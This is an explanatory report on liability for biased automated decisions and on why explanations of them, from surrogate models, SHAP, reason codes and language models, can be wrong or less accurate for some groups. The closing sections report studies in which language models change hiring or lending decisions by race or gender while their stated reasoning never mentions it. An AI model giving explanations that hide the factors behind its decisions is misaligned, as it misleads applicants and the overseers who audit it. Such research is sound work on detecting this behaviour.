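# Liability for biased automated decisions and the explanations given for them

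## Automated decisions, their explanations and who can be held liable

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a human makes relying largely on the system's output. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets credit, employers to shortlist applicants, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. Landlords, insurers and benefits agencies use them too. These are high-risk settings, meaning fields in which an automated decision seriously affects a person. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines "high-risk" more narrowly. The person often receives an explanation with the decision, in many cases because the law requires one. The decision may disadvantage people of one race or sex, and the explanation may misstate how the system reached it. Liability is legal responsibility for such failures.

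Two parties might owe that duty. The developer builds or supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it to make or inform decisions about people. EU law calls the developer the "provider", as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A bank that builds its own model and uses it for such decisions is both developer and deployer.

### From the model to the refusal

Suppose a lender buys a scoring model. The developer trained it on records of past loans, adjusting it until its outputs fit who repaid and who did not. The model turns the income, debts and length of employment on an applicant's form into a score. The lender refuses her because her score is below a cut-off that the lender chose. The developer has already shaped this result through the model, and the lender through the cut-off.

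In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must send her an adverse action notice, which gives the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tells her how to obtain them. With an old-fashioned scorecard this is easy, since anyone can see how many points each answer earned. It is harder with newer models. Examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lenders, found car lenders using models that in some cases had more than a thousand input variables (*Supervisory Highlights*, 2025). Nobody can read the reasons directly off such a model, so lenders use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterward.

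That method may come from yet another company. *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by the research organization FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, tests diagnostic tools from seven technology firms, along with open-source ones, to see whether they help lenders manage their models as the law requires. So the letter an applicant receives can rest on one firm's model, another firm's explanation tool and the lender's own wording.

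A real case from Austria had a similar chain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings. The woman had dealt with the operator, but the scoring company knew how her rating was produced. She went to court to get that information, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the ruling.

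### Kinds of explanation

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex one. An analyst runs many applications through the complex model, records the outputs, and trains a small model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce them. The imitation is usually judged by its fidelity to the complex model. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures fidelity in several ways, the simplest of which is the share of cases in which the surrogate's prediction matches the complex model's output. At 95% fidelity by this measure, the two disagree in one case out of twenty. Even when they agree, they may do so for different reasons, so matching outputs do not prove that the surrogate shows the complex model's actual reasons.

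A decision tree that covers every applicant is a global explanation. A refused applicant usually wants a local explanation, which covers only her own case. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that the choice depends on the legal question, since a single contested decision calls for a local explanation, while a dispute over the safety of a whole system may call for a global one.

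Feature attributions are local, meaning that they explain a single decision. They give each input a number for how far it pushed the decision one way or the other. For example, a short employment history might count most against a loan and a good income most in its favor. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, as a surrogate for the model near that one case. The weights in that formula are the explanation.

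SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model scores the average applicant at 50 and this applicant at 40. Knowing only her income would move the estimate to 60, and knowing only her debts would move it to 35. If income comes first, it adds 10 and the debts then take away 20. If the debts come first, they take away 15 and income then adds 5. SHAP averages each input's effect over the possible orders, giving income +7.5 and debts −17.5, which add up to the ten-point shortfall. With many inputs, the software has to estimate these quantities from samples. Fresz and colleagues warn that LIME and SHAP may not describe the model correctly.

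A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have altered the outcome. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might be told that she would have got it with five years in her job. This gives her something she can act on and lets firms keep the workings of their models secret.

Reason codes are the stock phrases on a refusal letter, such as "length of residence". In US credit law, they fall under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal ban on discrimination in lending. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. One acceptable way to choose them is to compare the applicant's score on each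 factor with the average for people who only just passed. If those people averaged 40 points for income and 30 for length of residence, and the applicant earned 35 and 10, length of residence comes first because the gap is larger. Ticking the nearest phrase on a form is not enough. In the regulation's own example, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a creditor that considers only references from banks and similar institutions must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

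The newest kind of explanation is free text from a language model, the sort of system behind chatbots. A lender might give the model a list of attributions to turn into a paragraph, or ask it for both the decision and the justification. The text reads well whether or not it is true. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to justify decisions and then to justify the opposite decisions in the same scenarios. The models produced the reversed justification in 396 of 400 comparisons, and the other four failed because of technical errors. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence of what drove a decision.

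The content of an explanation can also vary with the person it is about. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), whose data include German credit records, lists 34 statistically significant differences in what explanations mentioned and six in their tone. Some of these differences are between social groups, and others are between versions of the same case with the protected characteristic hidden or swapped.

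### Three failures

An automated refusal can go wrong for the applicant in three ways. The decision may be biased, either because it treats people worse for having a protected characteristic or because it unintentionally does unjustified harm to a protected group. The explanation may be wrong, giving reasons that did not produce the outcome. Or the explanation may be less accurate or less useful for one group than for everyone else. Claimants can easily confuse these problems and may then sue under the wrong law.

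A biased decision can come with an accurate explanation. For example, a model might give points for length of residence, and one ethnic group might move house more often for reasons that have little to do with repaying loans. A refusal notice giving "length of residence" as the reason would be accurate, but the decision may still be discriminatory. That wording is acceptable under the CFPB's commentary, since a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. CFPB examiners found something similar in the outcomes of credit card lenders, whose Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white ones. For most of the scoring models they reviewed, the examiners identified alternatives that appeared to narrow the disparities meaningfully with comparable predictive performance. They worked from approvals and prices, so their finding would stand even if every refusal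 letter had been correct.

A model can be biased even when its outcomes are equal. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The model approves both, but it weighs debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. If the explanation accurately reflects this difference, the fault lies in the model's reasoning, not in the explanation.

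In the Austrian phone contract case, by contrast, the explanation failed but no one alleged bias. The German news site heise online reports in *ECJ* that the information Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to the customer certified very good creditworthiness, yet the operator had turned her down for poor credit. Her case rested on data protection law. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company has to explain any discrepancy between the actual result and the one it communicated.

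Sometimes people get no explanation for a decision and suspect bias that investigators then don't find. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's and that customer service could not tell him why. The New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed nearly 400,000 applications. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women, but poor transparency. When the regulator asked, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, could name the factors behind the decision in every complaint. US law had not required it to tell the customers, because lenders must give reasons for refusing credit but not for the size of a limit.

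The clearest evidence that an explanation can be worse for one group even when the decision is even-handed comes from hospital data. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a model on intensive care records to predict which patients would die. It flagged men and women at nearly the same rate, one percentage point apart. They then fitted a decision tree as a surrogate and compared its fidelity by sex. The size of the fidelity gap, the difference in fidelity between groups, depended heavily on the measure. It was 8.1 points for how well the tree ranked patients in line with the model's predictions, but only 1.2 points for the share of answers that matched the model's.

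This last failure is partly related to a wrong explanation. A surrogate that always matched its model would have no fidelity gap, so a gap means that some people's explanations are wrong, though any given member of the worse-served group may still receive a correct one. An accurate explanation can also serve a group badly. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) cites earlier work by Artelt and Hammer, who found that counterfactual explanations are often more complex for one group than for another. For example, a woman who must change four things to get a loan has a worse explanation than a man who must change one, even if both explanations are accurate.

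Biased decisions and faulty explanations can occur together. In 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, had failed to guard against unequal outcomes in its lending, and separately that its adverse action notices were inaccurate and unspecific. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported in *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

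### Routes to liability

The most direct claim over a wrong explanation is breach of a duty to explain. The claimant does not have to show that the decision was biased. ECOA and Regulation B place this duty on the creditor. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to credit assessment and employment from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

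Discrimination law applies to the decision. US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm that a neutral practice causes to a protected group, whatever the intent. The nearest EU concepts are direct and indirect discrimination. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B, which covers US lending, no longer contains the provisions that supported disparate-impact claims, as Orrick reported in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

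Product liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, often without proof that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it is not as safe as the law entitles people to expect, a test that fits an exploding battery better than a refused loan. Negligence makes a party pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. It could in principle apply to a developer who tested a model badly or a deployer who relied on it without checking.

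None of these routes deals directly with explanations that are worse for one group, so a claimant has to fit that failure into one of them. The choice of route also doesn't always settle who is liable. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CJEU treated a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA as itself the "decision" because it played a "determining role" in what the lender did. Rules on automated decisions could therefore apply to SCHUFA, even though the lender sent the refusal.

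Damages, including punitive damages meant to punish the wrongdoer, go to the person who suffered the wrong. A creditor that breaks ECOA owes the applicant her actual losses and, unless it is a public body, can owe up to $10,000 in punitive damages (*Title 15, §1691e*, PolicyRisk). In a class action, where many applicants sue together, punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. For willful breaches, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit reports, entitles a consumer to actual losses or a sum between $100 and $1,000, along with any punitive damages the court allows (GovInfo).

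A penalty goes to a public authority and does not by itself compensate refused borrowers. Earnest, for example, paid its $2.5 million to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (*Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Supervisors can also demand changes without asking for money. The CFPB's examiners told the car lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick reasons for their notices, which may help future applicants but does not compensate those who have already received a notice with the wrong reasons.

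### The lender example

In this example, the lender from the start of this section receives 10,000 applications from two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic such as race. The lender is the deployer, and the company that sold it the scoring model is the developer. A surrogate model produces the explanations. The numbers are invented and stay the same throughout.

| | Group A | Group B |
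|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 4,800 (60%) | 840 (42%) |
| Refused | 3,200 | 1,160 |
| Cases in which the surrogate matches the model | 95% | 80% |

The table does not show whether the two groups differ in income, debts or repayment history, or which applicants received the wrong reasons.

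## Why explanations are less accurate for some groups

In the lender example, the surrogate matches the scoring model in 95% of group A's cases but only 80% of group B's. A gap like this can arise without anyone intending it, because any surrogate leaves something out, and what it leaves out may matter more for one group than for another.

### One cut-off for two groups

*What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that approves members of one group if they score above 6 and members of another if they score above 5. The difference might come from an adjustment the developer made for fairness. The surrogate used to explain the model applies one cut-off to everybody.

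If the groups are equally large, the surrogate's cut-off settles near 5.5, which is wrong for both. The model rejects someone who needs a 6 and scores 5.7, but the surrogate predicts approval. The model approves someone who needs a 5 and scores 5.2, but the surrogate predicts refusal.

If one group is a minority, the surrogate's cut-off moves towards the majority's. Dai and colleagues ran LIME on data in which 27% of people needed a 6, and the cut-off it fitted was much closer to the majority's 5.

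Suppose 10,000 people, 2,700 of them in the minority, have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. A surrogate with a cut-off of 5.5 gives a different result from the model for about 365 members of the majority and 135 of the minority, which is 5% of each group. Moving the cut-off to 5 removes the majority's errors but doubles the minority's to 270, or 10% of the group. Overall fidelity still rises from 95% to 97.3%, so software that maximizes overall fidelity will choose the cut-off that is less accurate for the minority.

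An inaccurate explanation can mislead people who act on it. A minority applicant with a score of 4.8 would be told that she needs a 5. She could raise her score to 5.3, apply again and still be refused.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's very simple formulas may be part of the problem and that a shallow decision tree might do better. The tree could first split applicants by group and then apply the right cut-off to each group. But it would need group membership as an input, and lenders generally keep characteristics such as race and sex out of their models.

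### Group information in other inputs

Leaving out race or sex doesn't solve the problem, because other permitted inputs can act as proxies for these protected characteristics, as a postcode may for race. A complex model can combine several weak proxies and in effect apply a different cut-off to each group. A simple surrogate may be unable to reproduce those different cut-offs.

Balagopalan and colleagues left the protected characteristic out of their models and still found fidelity gaps between groups. In all four of their datasets, they could predict group membership from the remaining inputs significantly better than chance. They rebuilt their intensive care models with only ten inputs, chosen because none carried information about sex. For the two kinds of global surrogate they tested, the gap in how often the surrogates matched the model fell from between 0.9 and 2.2 points to 0.6 points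 or less. A gap of up to 6.6 points remained in how well decision trees ranked the patients. The researchers attribute this to the reduced model predicting death for only about 3% of patients, which makes the ranking measure unstable.

### Thin data and different relationships

Minorities also tend to have fewer records for a model to learn from. In real data it is hard to tell how much this affects the accuracy of explanations, since a small group usually differs from the majority in other ways. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, therefore simulated 20,000 people and varied one factor at a time, using LIME to explain each model.

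When the model's inputs did not include group membership, the fidelity gap was about 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data, so scarcity alone had little effect. The gap reached about 4.5 points when the researchers removed the disadvantaged group's members with low values on one input. It was largest, at 27.6 points for a neural network, when they made the same input predict the outcome differently in the two groups. In lending, this could happen if years at the same address predicted repayment well for one group and badly for the other.

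These results fit the cut-off example. A surrogate can be accurate for a tiny minority if the same rule applies to everybody. When the rules differ, it can't fit every group equally well, and the larger group has more weight in the fit.

Results were less consistent on real data. In a dataset of US incomes, Mhasawade and colleagues treated men as the disadvantaged group because their incomes were harder to predict. Raising men's share of the training data from 5% to 50% cut the gap from 3.8 to 1.4 points for one logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, but barely changed it for one of the neural networks. In the simulations where the outcome depended on group membership, gaps were smaller if the model received the group as an input. A lender barred from using that input could not reduce the gap this way.

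### Measuring the gap

Let B(x) be the model's output for a person x, and E(x) the explanation's prediction of that output. For N people, fidelity is:

F = (number of people for whom E(x) = B(x)) ÷ N

F(j) is the same share calculated only for group j. Balagopalan and colleagues define two fidelity gaps. One is the shortfall of the worst-served group against the average:

Shortfall = F − the lowest F(j)

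The other is the average difference between pairs of groups. With G groups there are G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so:

Pairwise gap = [2 ÷ (G(G − 1))] × the sum of |F(j) − F(k)| over all pairs

For the lender, the surrogate matches the model in 7,600 of group A's 8,000 cases (95%) and 1,600 of group B's 2,000 (80%). Average fidelity is 9,200 ÷ 10,000, or 92%, so the shortfall is 92 − 80 = 12 points. There is only one pair of groups, so the pairwise gap is 95 − 80 = 15 points. A vendor could truthfully advertise "92% fidelity" even though group B's applicants would have a one-in-five chance of a mismatch.

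Fidelity across all applicants doesn't show how accurate the refusal letters are, because each group's 400 mismatches include approved applicants as well as refused ones. If all of group B's mismatches were among its 1,160 refusals, 34% of its refused applicants would have an explanation that predicts the wrong outcome. The mismatches could also all be among approved applicants, who don't receive refusal letters.

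### What the 2022 study found

Balagopalan and colleagues calculated both gaps on four datasets that fairness researchers often use. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, and explained both models with LIME, SHAP, a decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. They kept a tenth of the records for testing and repeated the procedure five times. The table shows the results for LIME explaining the neural networks, in percentage points.

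| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Shortfall | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,842 income records | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| 20,427 law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| 21,139 intensive care records | Death | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 6,150 defendants | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The researchers summarize their findings as gaps of up to 7% between groups and shortfalls of up to 21% against the average. The 21% figure is for the law students, but the 7% maximum is too low, because the gap between men and women in the income records was 20.6 points. Most of the gaps were small, though. LIME explained eight models, and the pairwise gap was under 2.5 points for six of them.

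The law school result is also fragile. Because 95% of the students passed, the researchers evened out the numbers of passes and failures before training the model. Without that step, the pairwise gap for LIME and the neural network was 2.9 points instead of 12.2.

The group with the least accurate explanations was often not the minority. With two groups, the worse-off group's shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-off group's share of the records. In the income records, the shortfall was 6.9 and the gap was 20.6, so women, who got the better explanations, made up about a third of the records, and men, the majority, got the worse ones. For the decision trees and additive models, the majority had the lowest fidelity in seven of 16 combinations, the smallest group in six, and some other group in three. A claimant from a minority therefore can't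 assume that her group gets the worse explanations.

A biased model also doesn't necessarily produce a large fidelity gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a link between the two, because the income and law school models were both unfair and badly explained. But in their defendant data, no method had a pairwise gap above 2.4 points, even though the rate of predicted reoffending differed by about 22 points between the two racial groups.

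Whether fidelity gaps lead to worse decisions is less certain. The researchers simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. Larger gaps made the officer's decisions less accurate for one sex than for the other. The researchers estimated that this could cause wrong decisions on more than 200 of the roughly 60,000 law school applications made each year. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved in the study, says in MIT News' *In bias we trust?* that the difference in decision quality is around one percentage point and that such small differences can accumulate.

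The simulation uses little evidence about how people respond to explanations. In an experiment with beer reviews, users given a good explanation decided correctly 93% of the time when the model was right and 65% when it was wrong. The researchers used these figures for good explanations and assumed 90% and 68% for poor ones. With these figures, users do better with a poor explanation when the model is wrong, because the explanation makes them suspicious.

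### Why a matching prediction doesn't prove the reason

SHAP had no fidelity gap in this study when it used every input, but this doesn't show that SHAP solves the problem, because its contributions add up to the model's output by construction. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer inputs, significant gaps appeared. A refusal letter is limited in the same way, since it usually gives only a few reasons.

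A surrogate can also predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. Suppose the lender's model penalizes people who have recently moved house, while the surrogate penalizes people who have recently changed jobs. Most applicants who did one also did the other, so the surrogate and the model nearly always agree. An applicant who did both will read that her employment was too short, but the model gave that no weight, so staying longer in the job won't help her. Her case still counts as a match when fidelity is measured, and if the overlap between moving and changing jobs is equally strong in both groups, there won't be a fidelity gap. The number of people who receive a wrong reason can therefore exceed the lender's 800 mismatches.

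Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, test more directly whether an explanation identifies the inputs the model relied on. They use "fidelity" for two such tests rather than for a comparison of outputs. If the model is a simple formula whose true weights are known, they count how many of the explanation's five most important inputs are also among the model's own top five. For other models, they add random noise to every input except the explanation's top five. If the prediction then changes a lot, the explanation has missed something that mattered.

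They also measure three other properties:

- **Stability:** similar people should get similar explanations. An applicant who earns $10 more than another should not receive a completely different list of reasons.
- **Consistency:** the same application should get the same explanation each time. This can fail because methods such as LIME draw random samples.
- **Sparsity:** an explanation that relies on fewer inputs is easier to understand.

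Explanations that cite more inputs for one group than another aren't always flawed. If the model uses more inputs for that group, an explanation as short as the other group's would be less accurate.

The researchers tested six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on German credit records, school students' results and data on criminal defendants. They compared the sexes in the credit and school data, and racial groups among the defendants. Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. The rate was 31% for both the noise test and sparsity, 14% for stability and 11% for the comparison with true weights. Only one of 36 consistency comparisons was significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 162, so some of the differences are probably real, but most comparisons showed no significant difference.

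SHAP showed no gap between groups when judged by its outputs, but on the two fidelity tests it showed significant differences between groups more often than any other method. A developer could therefore report no gap and a claimant's expert could report a significant one for the same explanations, and both could be right because they measured different things.

Across the three datasets combined, significant differences between groups in the noise test were more common with neural networks than with simple models. In the credit data, however, three of the six methods showed a significant difference with the logistic regression and none did with the neural network, so the results don't give lenders a simple rule.

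### Later evidence

Newer studies mostly support the finding that explanation quality differs between groups, but not that the same group always gets the worse explanations. The largest, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), examined text instead of tables of figures. It used six methods to explain five language models, all small by current standards, and compared explanations of sentences about men and women. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of 5,040 test runs. In 54.8%, it was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally called a small effect.

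Those percentages are much higher than the 18.5% from 2022, partly because the model's task in two of the four datasets was to identify the gender in the sentence, which is very different from deciding on a loan. Differences were less common on defendants' records rewritten as text, where gender mattered less. Two measures that delete words to see how the prediction changes still found significant differences in 63% of runs there, but two gentler versions found them in under 40%. The largest model also tended to show fewer differences on these records. Which gender had the better explanations varied, and seemed to depend more on the model than on the explanation method.

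Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on sentence pairs that were identical except for gendered words. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference. Biased training data can't easily account for that, so the researchers conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute.

Explanations are sometimes less accurate for men in other settings too. Popoola and Sheppard describe research on image classifiers in which the heat maps meant to show which parts of an image the model used were less precise for men.

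*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) measures how well explanations agree with the reasons people give. Agreement differed between demographic groups, and a gap remained when the researchers switched to a more accurate model. An explanation can agree with human reasoning and still be wrong about the model, so these results are evidence about how convincing explanations are, not about their fidelity to the model.

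All of these studies used research datasets. None of them tested a model that a lender was actually using.

### How language models word their justifications

Explanations written by a language model can also differ in length and tone between groups. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, the independent researcher Gautam Veldanda wrote 80 prompt templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each template had two versions that differed only in a name or other detail signalling the person's sex, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. Five language models responded to both versions of each template, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

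The prompt stated the decision, so the study measures how the models worded their justifications, not whether the reasons were true.

Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading difficulty, and reported significant disparities on all of them. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, though the median was 13.5. The average difference ranged from 74 words for Qwen3 32B to under 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

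The statistics behind this headline are weak. For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference, which doesn't show who got the longer text, and tested whether these differences were greater than zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, so the test will come out significant whenever the wording varies at all. Several of the reported p-values are about the smallest this test can produce with 400 pairs.

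The effect sizes have the same problem. The study divides the average absolute difference by its standard deviation and calls any result of 0.8 or more "large". If the differences were just bell-shaped noise that favored neither group, this calculation would give about 1.3. The study's overall figures range from 0.46 to 0.86, so even those it calls "large" are not evidence of unequal treatment.

The study does not compare explanations for two people from the same group, for example by swapping one Christian name for another. If those explanations also differed by 30 words, the group would not be the cause.

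Its figures on the direction of the differences are more informative, because random differences in opposite directions should roughly cancel out. Women's explanations were 17 words longer than men's on average and gave 1.25 more reasons. Muslims' explanations gave 1.55 fewer reasons than Christians' and were about half a school grade harder to read. Only these four of the 25 results were significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. The religion results are tentative because they come from only eight templates, each run through five models. Tone did not differ significantly in any comparison.

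In Veldanda's paper, explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for white people, which was not a significant difference, and those for people in more than one minority group were slightly longer. These results don't show the pattern in the imagined case that opens the paper, where a white man receives a detailed, encouraging rejection and a Black woman receives a curt one.

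## How an explanation can hide a biased decision

An accurate explanation can still hide bias. A loan refusal usually has several causes, and a lender that names only some of them may leave out the one that disadvantages a group.

### Two accurate reasons for one refusal

Suppose a simple model starts every applicant at 100 points. It takes off 20 points for moving house in the past two years and 10 for changing jobs, and it refuses anyone below 75. Only people who did both are refused, with 70 points. Two groups of 100 people apply:

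| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Moved house recently | 35 | 65 |
| Changed jobs recently | 25 | 25 |
| Did both and were refused | 15 | 25 |

People in the two groups change jobs equally often, so length of employment alone would not distinguish the groups. People in group B move house much more often, so length of residence is a proxy for group membership.

The lender now has to choose the principal reason for refusing a woman who did both. The CFPB's commentary gives two examples of acceptable methods, comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with the average of all applicants (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

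Half of all applicants moved and a quarter changed jobs, so the average applicant loses 10 points for residence and 2.5 for employment. The woman lost 20 for residence and 10 for employment, which is 10 and 7.5 points more than average, so the letter would list length of residence first.

The people who only just passed scored 80. All of them had moved house and none had changed jobs. The woman has the same number of points as they do for residence but 10 fewer for employment. The letter would therefore cite length of employment and leave out the proxy.

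Both letters would be true, since she would have got the loan if she had kept either her home or her job. But only the letter about residence points to the cause of the gap between the groups.

Different versions of SHAP can disagree in the same way. One version uses averages among similar applicants. The average score is 87.5 for everyone, 76 for people who moved and 74 for people who changed jobs. Residence takes away 11.5 points and employment 6 if residence is considered first, but employment takes away 13.5 and residence 4 if the order is reversed. Averaged over the two orders, residence takes away 7.75 points and employment 9.75, so employment counts for more. Another version, baseline Shapley, replaces her details one by one with those of an approved reference applicant. If that person had neither moved nor changed jobs, residence accounts for 20 points and employment for 10.

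| Method | Residence | Employment | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with all applicants | 10 | 7.5 | Residence |
| Comparison with those who just passed | 0 | 10 | Employment |
| SHAP with averages among similar applicants | 7.75 | 9.75 | Employment |
| Baseline Shapley | 20 | 10 | Residence |

Correlation between the inputs causes part of this disagreement. Most people who changed jobs had also moved, so a job change is evidence of a move, and SHAP with averages attributes part of the move's effect to employment. Even if the model did not use employment, this version of SHAP would assign it 3 of the 10 points by which the woman fell short of the average.

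Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that uses baseline Shapley to choose reasons, and the bank later applied to patent it. Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure as grouping related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history, and picking the factors with the largest contributions.

How inputs are grouped also affects which reasons rank highest. If a model records an applicant's address history in three inputs that each lower her score by 4 points, a job change that lowers it by 10 points outranks each of them, but the three together would outrank the job change. However, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the Shapley value of a group of inputs does not in general equal the sum of their separate values, so the lender has to calculate it for the whole group.

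None of this requires bad faith, though people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### How often explanation methods disagree

Data scientists run into such conflicts regularly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it.

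The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. They measured whether the methods picked the same top inputs, put them in the same order and agreed on the direction of each effect. On records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 inputs instead of seven. Disagreement with a neural network was similar to or stronger than with a logistic regression. But some pairs agreed closely, such as LIME and SHAP, which shared about 95% of their top features on images.

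Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to decide. Fresz and colleagues find no established way to settle such conflicts, although they think agreement between methods can suggest that an explanation is correct.

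A newer study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked them differently. Whether the applicant owned her home ranked first for LIME but eleventh for SHAP. These rankings cover the whole dataset, so they don't show how often individual letters would differ. Still, a lender investigating home ownership as a possible proxy would get very different results from the two methods.

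Tests of which explanation is more faithful to the model may not settle the matter, because they can disagree too. One test removes the inputs named in an explanation and checks whether the model's support for its decision falls. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the support remains. Suppose that either a recent move or a recent job change is enough for a refusal, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the move fails the removal test, since the job change still leads to a refusal, but it passes the other test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures, including these two, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test.

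### Language models that leave out the real factor

When a language model explains its own decision, the explanation can hide a bias by not mentioning it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not.

Researchers can detect omissions in a model's explanations by giving it two versions of the same application that differ only in a name or another signal of group membership. If the decision changes but the explanations never mention the signal, they are incomplete. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*.

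In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this method to hiring. They varied the names on real résumés from IT workers to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the advantage for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points.

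Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap in three commercial models when the prompt described the employer, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. They searched the written reasoning for keywords and had another model, GPT-4o, review it, and found no mention of race or gender. Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before answering, favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in one scenario. Changing the group signal reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge the signal in any of those cases.

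In four models whose internal workings were accessible, the researchers also identified patterns of activity that track race and gender. Neutralizing these patterns reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. It also worked when the only signal of race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, so race probably influenced the decisions.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for hidden factors. A language model read a sample of applications and suggested attributes that might matter. The researchers then created paired versions of each application and tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They counted a factor as unmentioned if a model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

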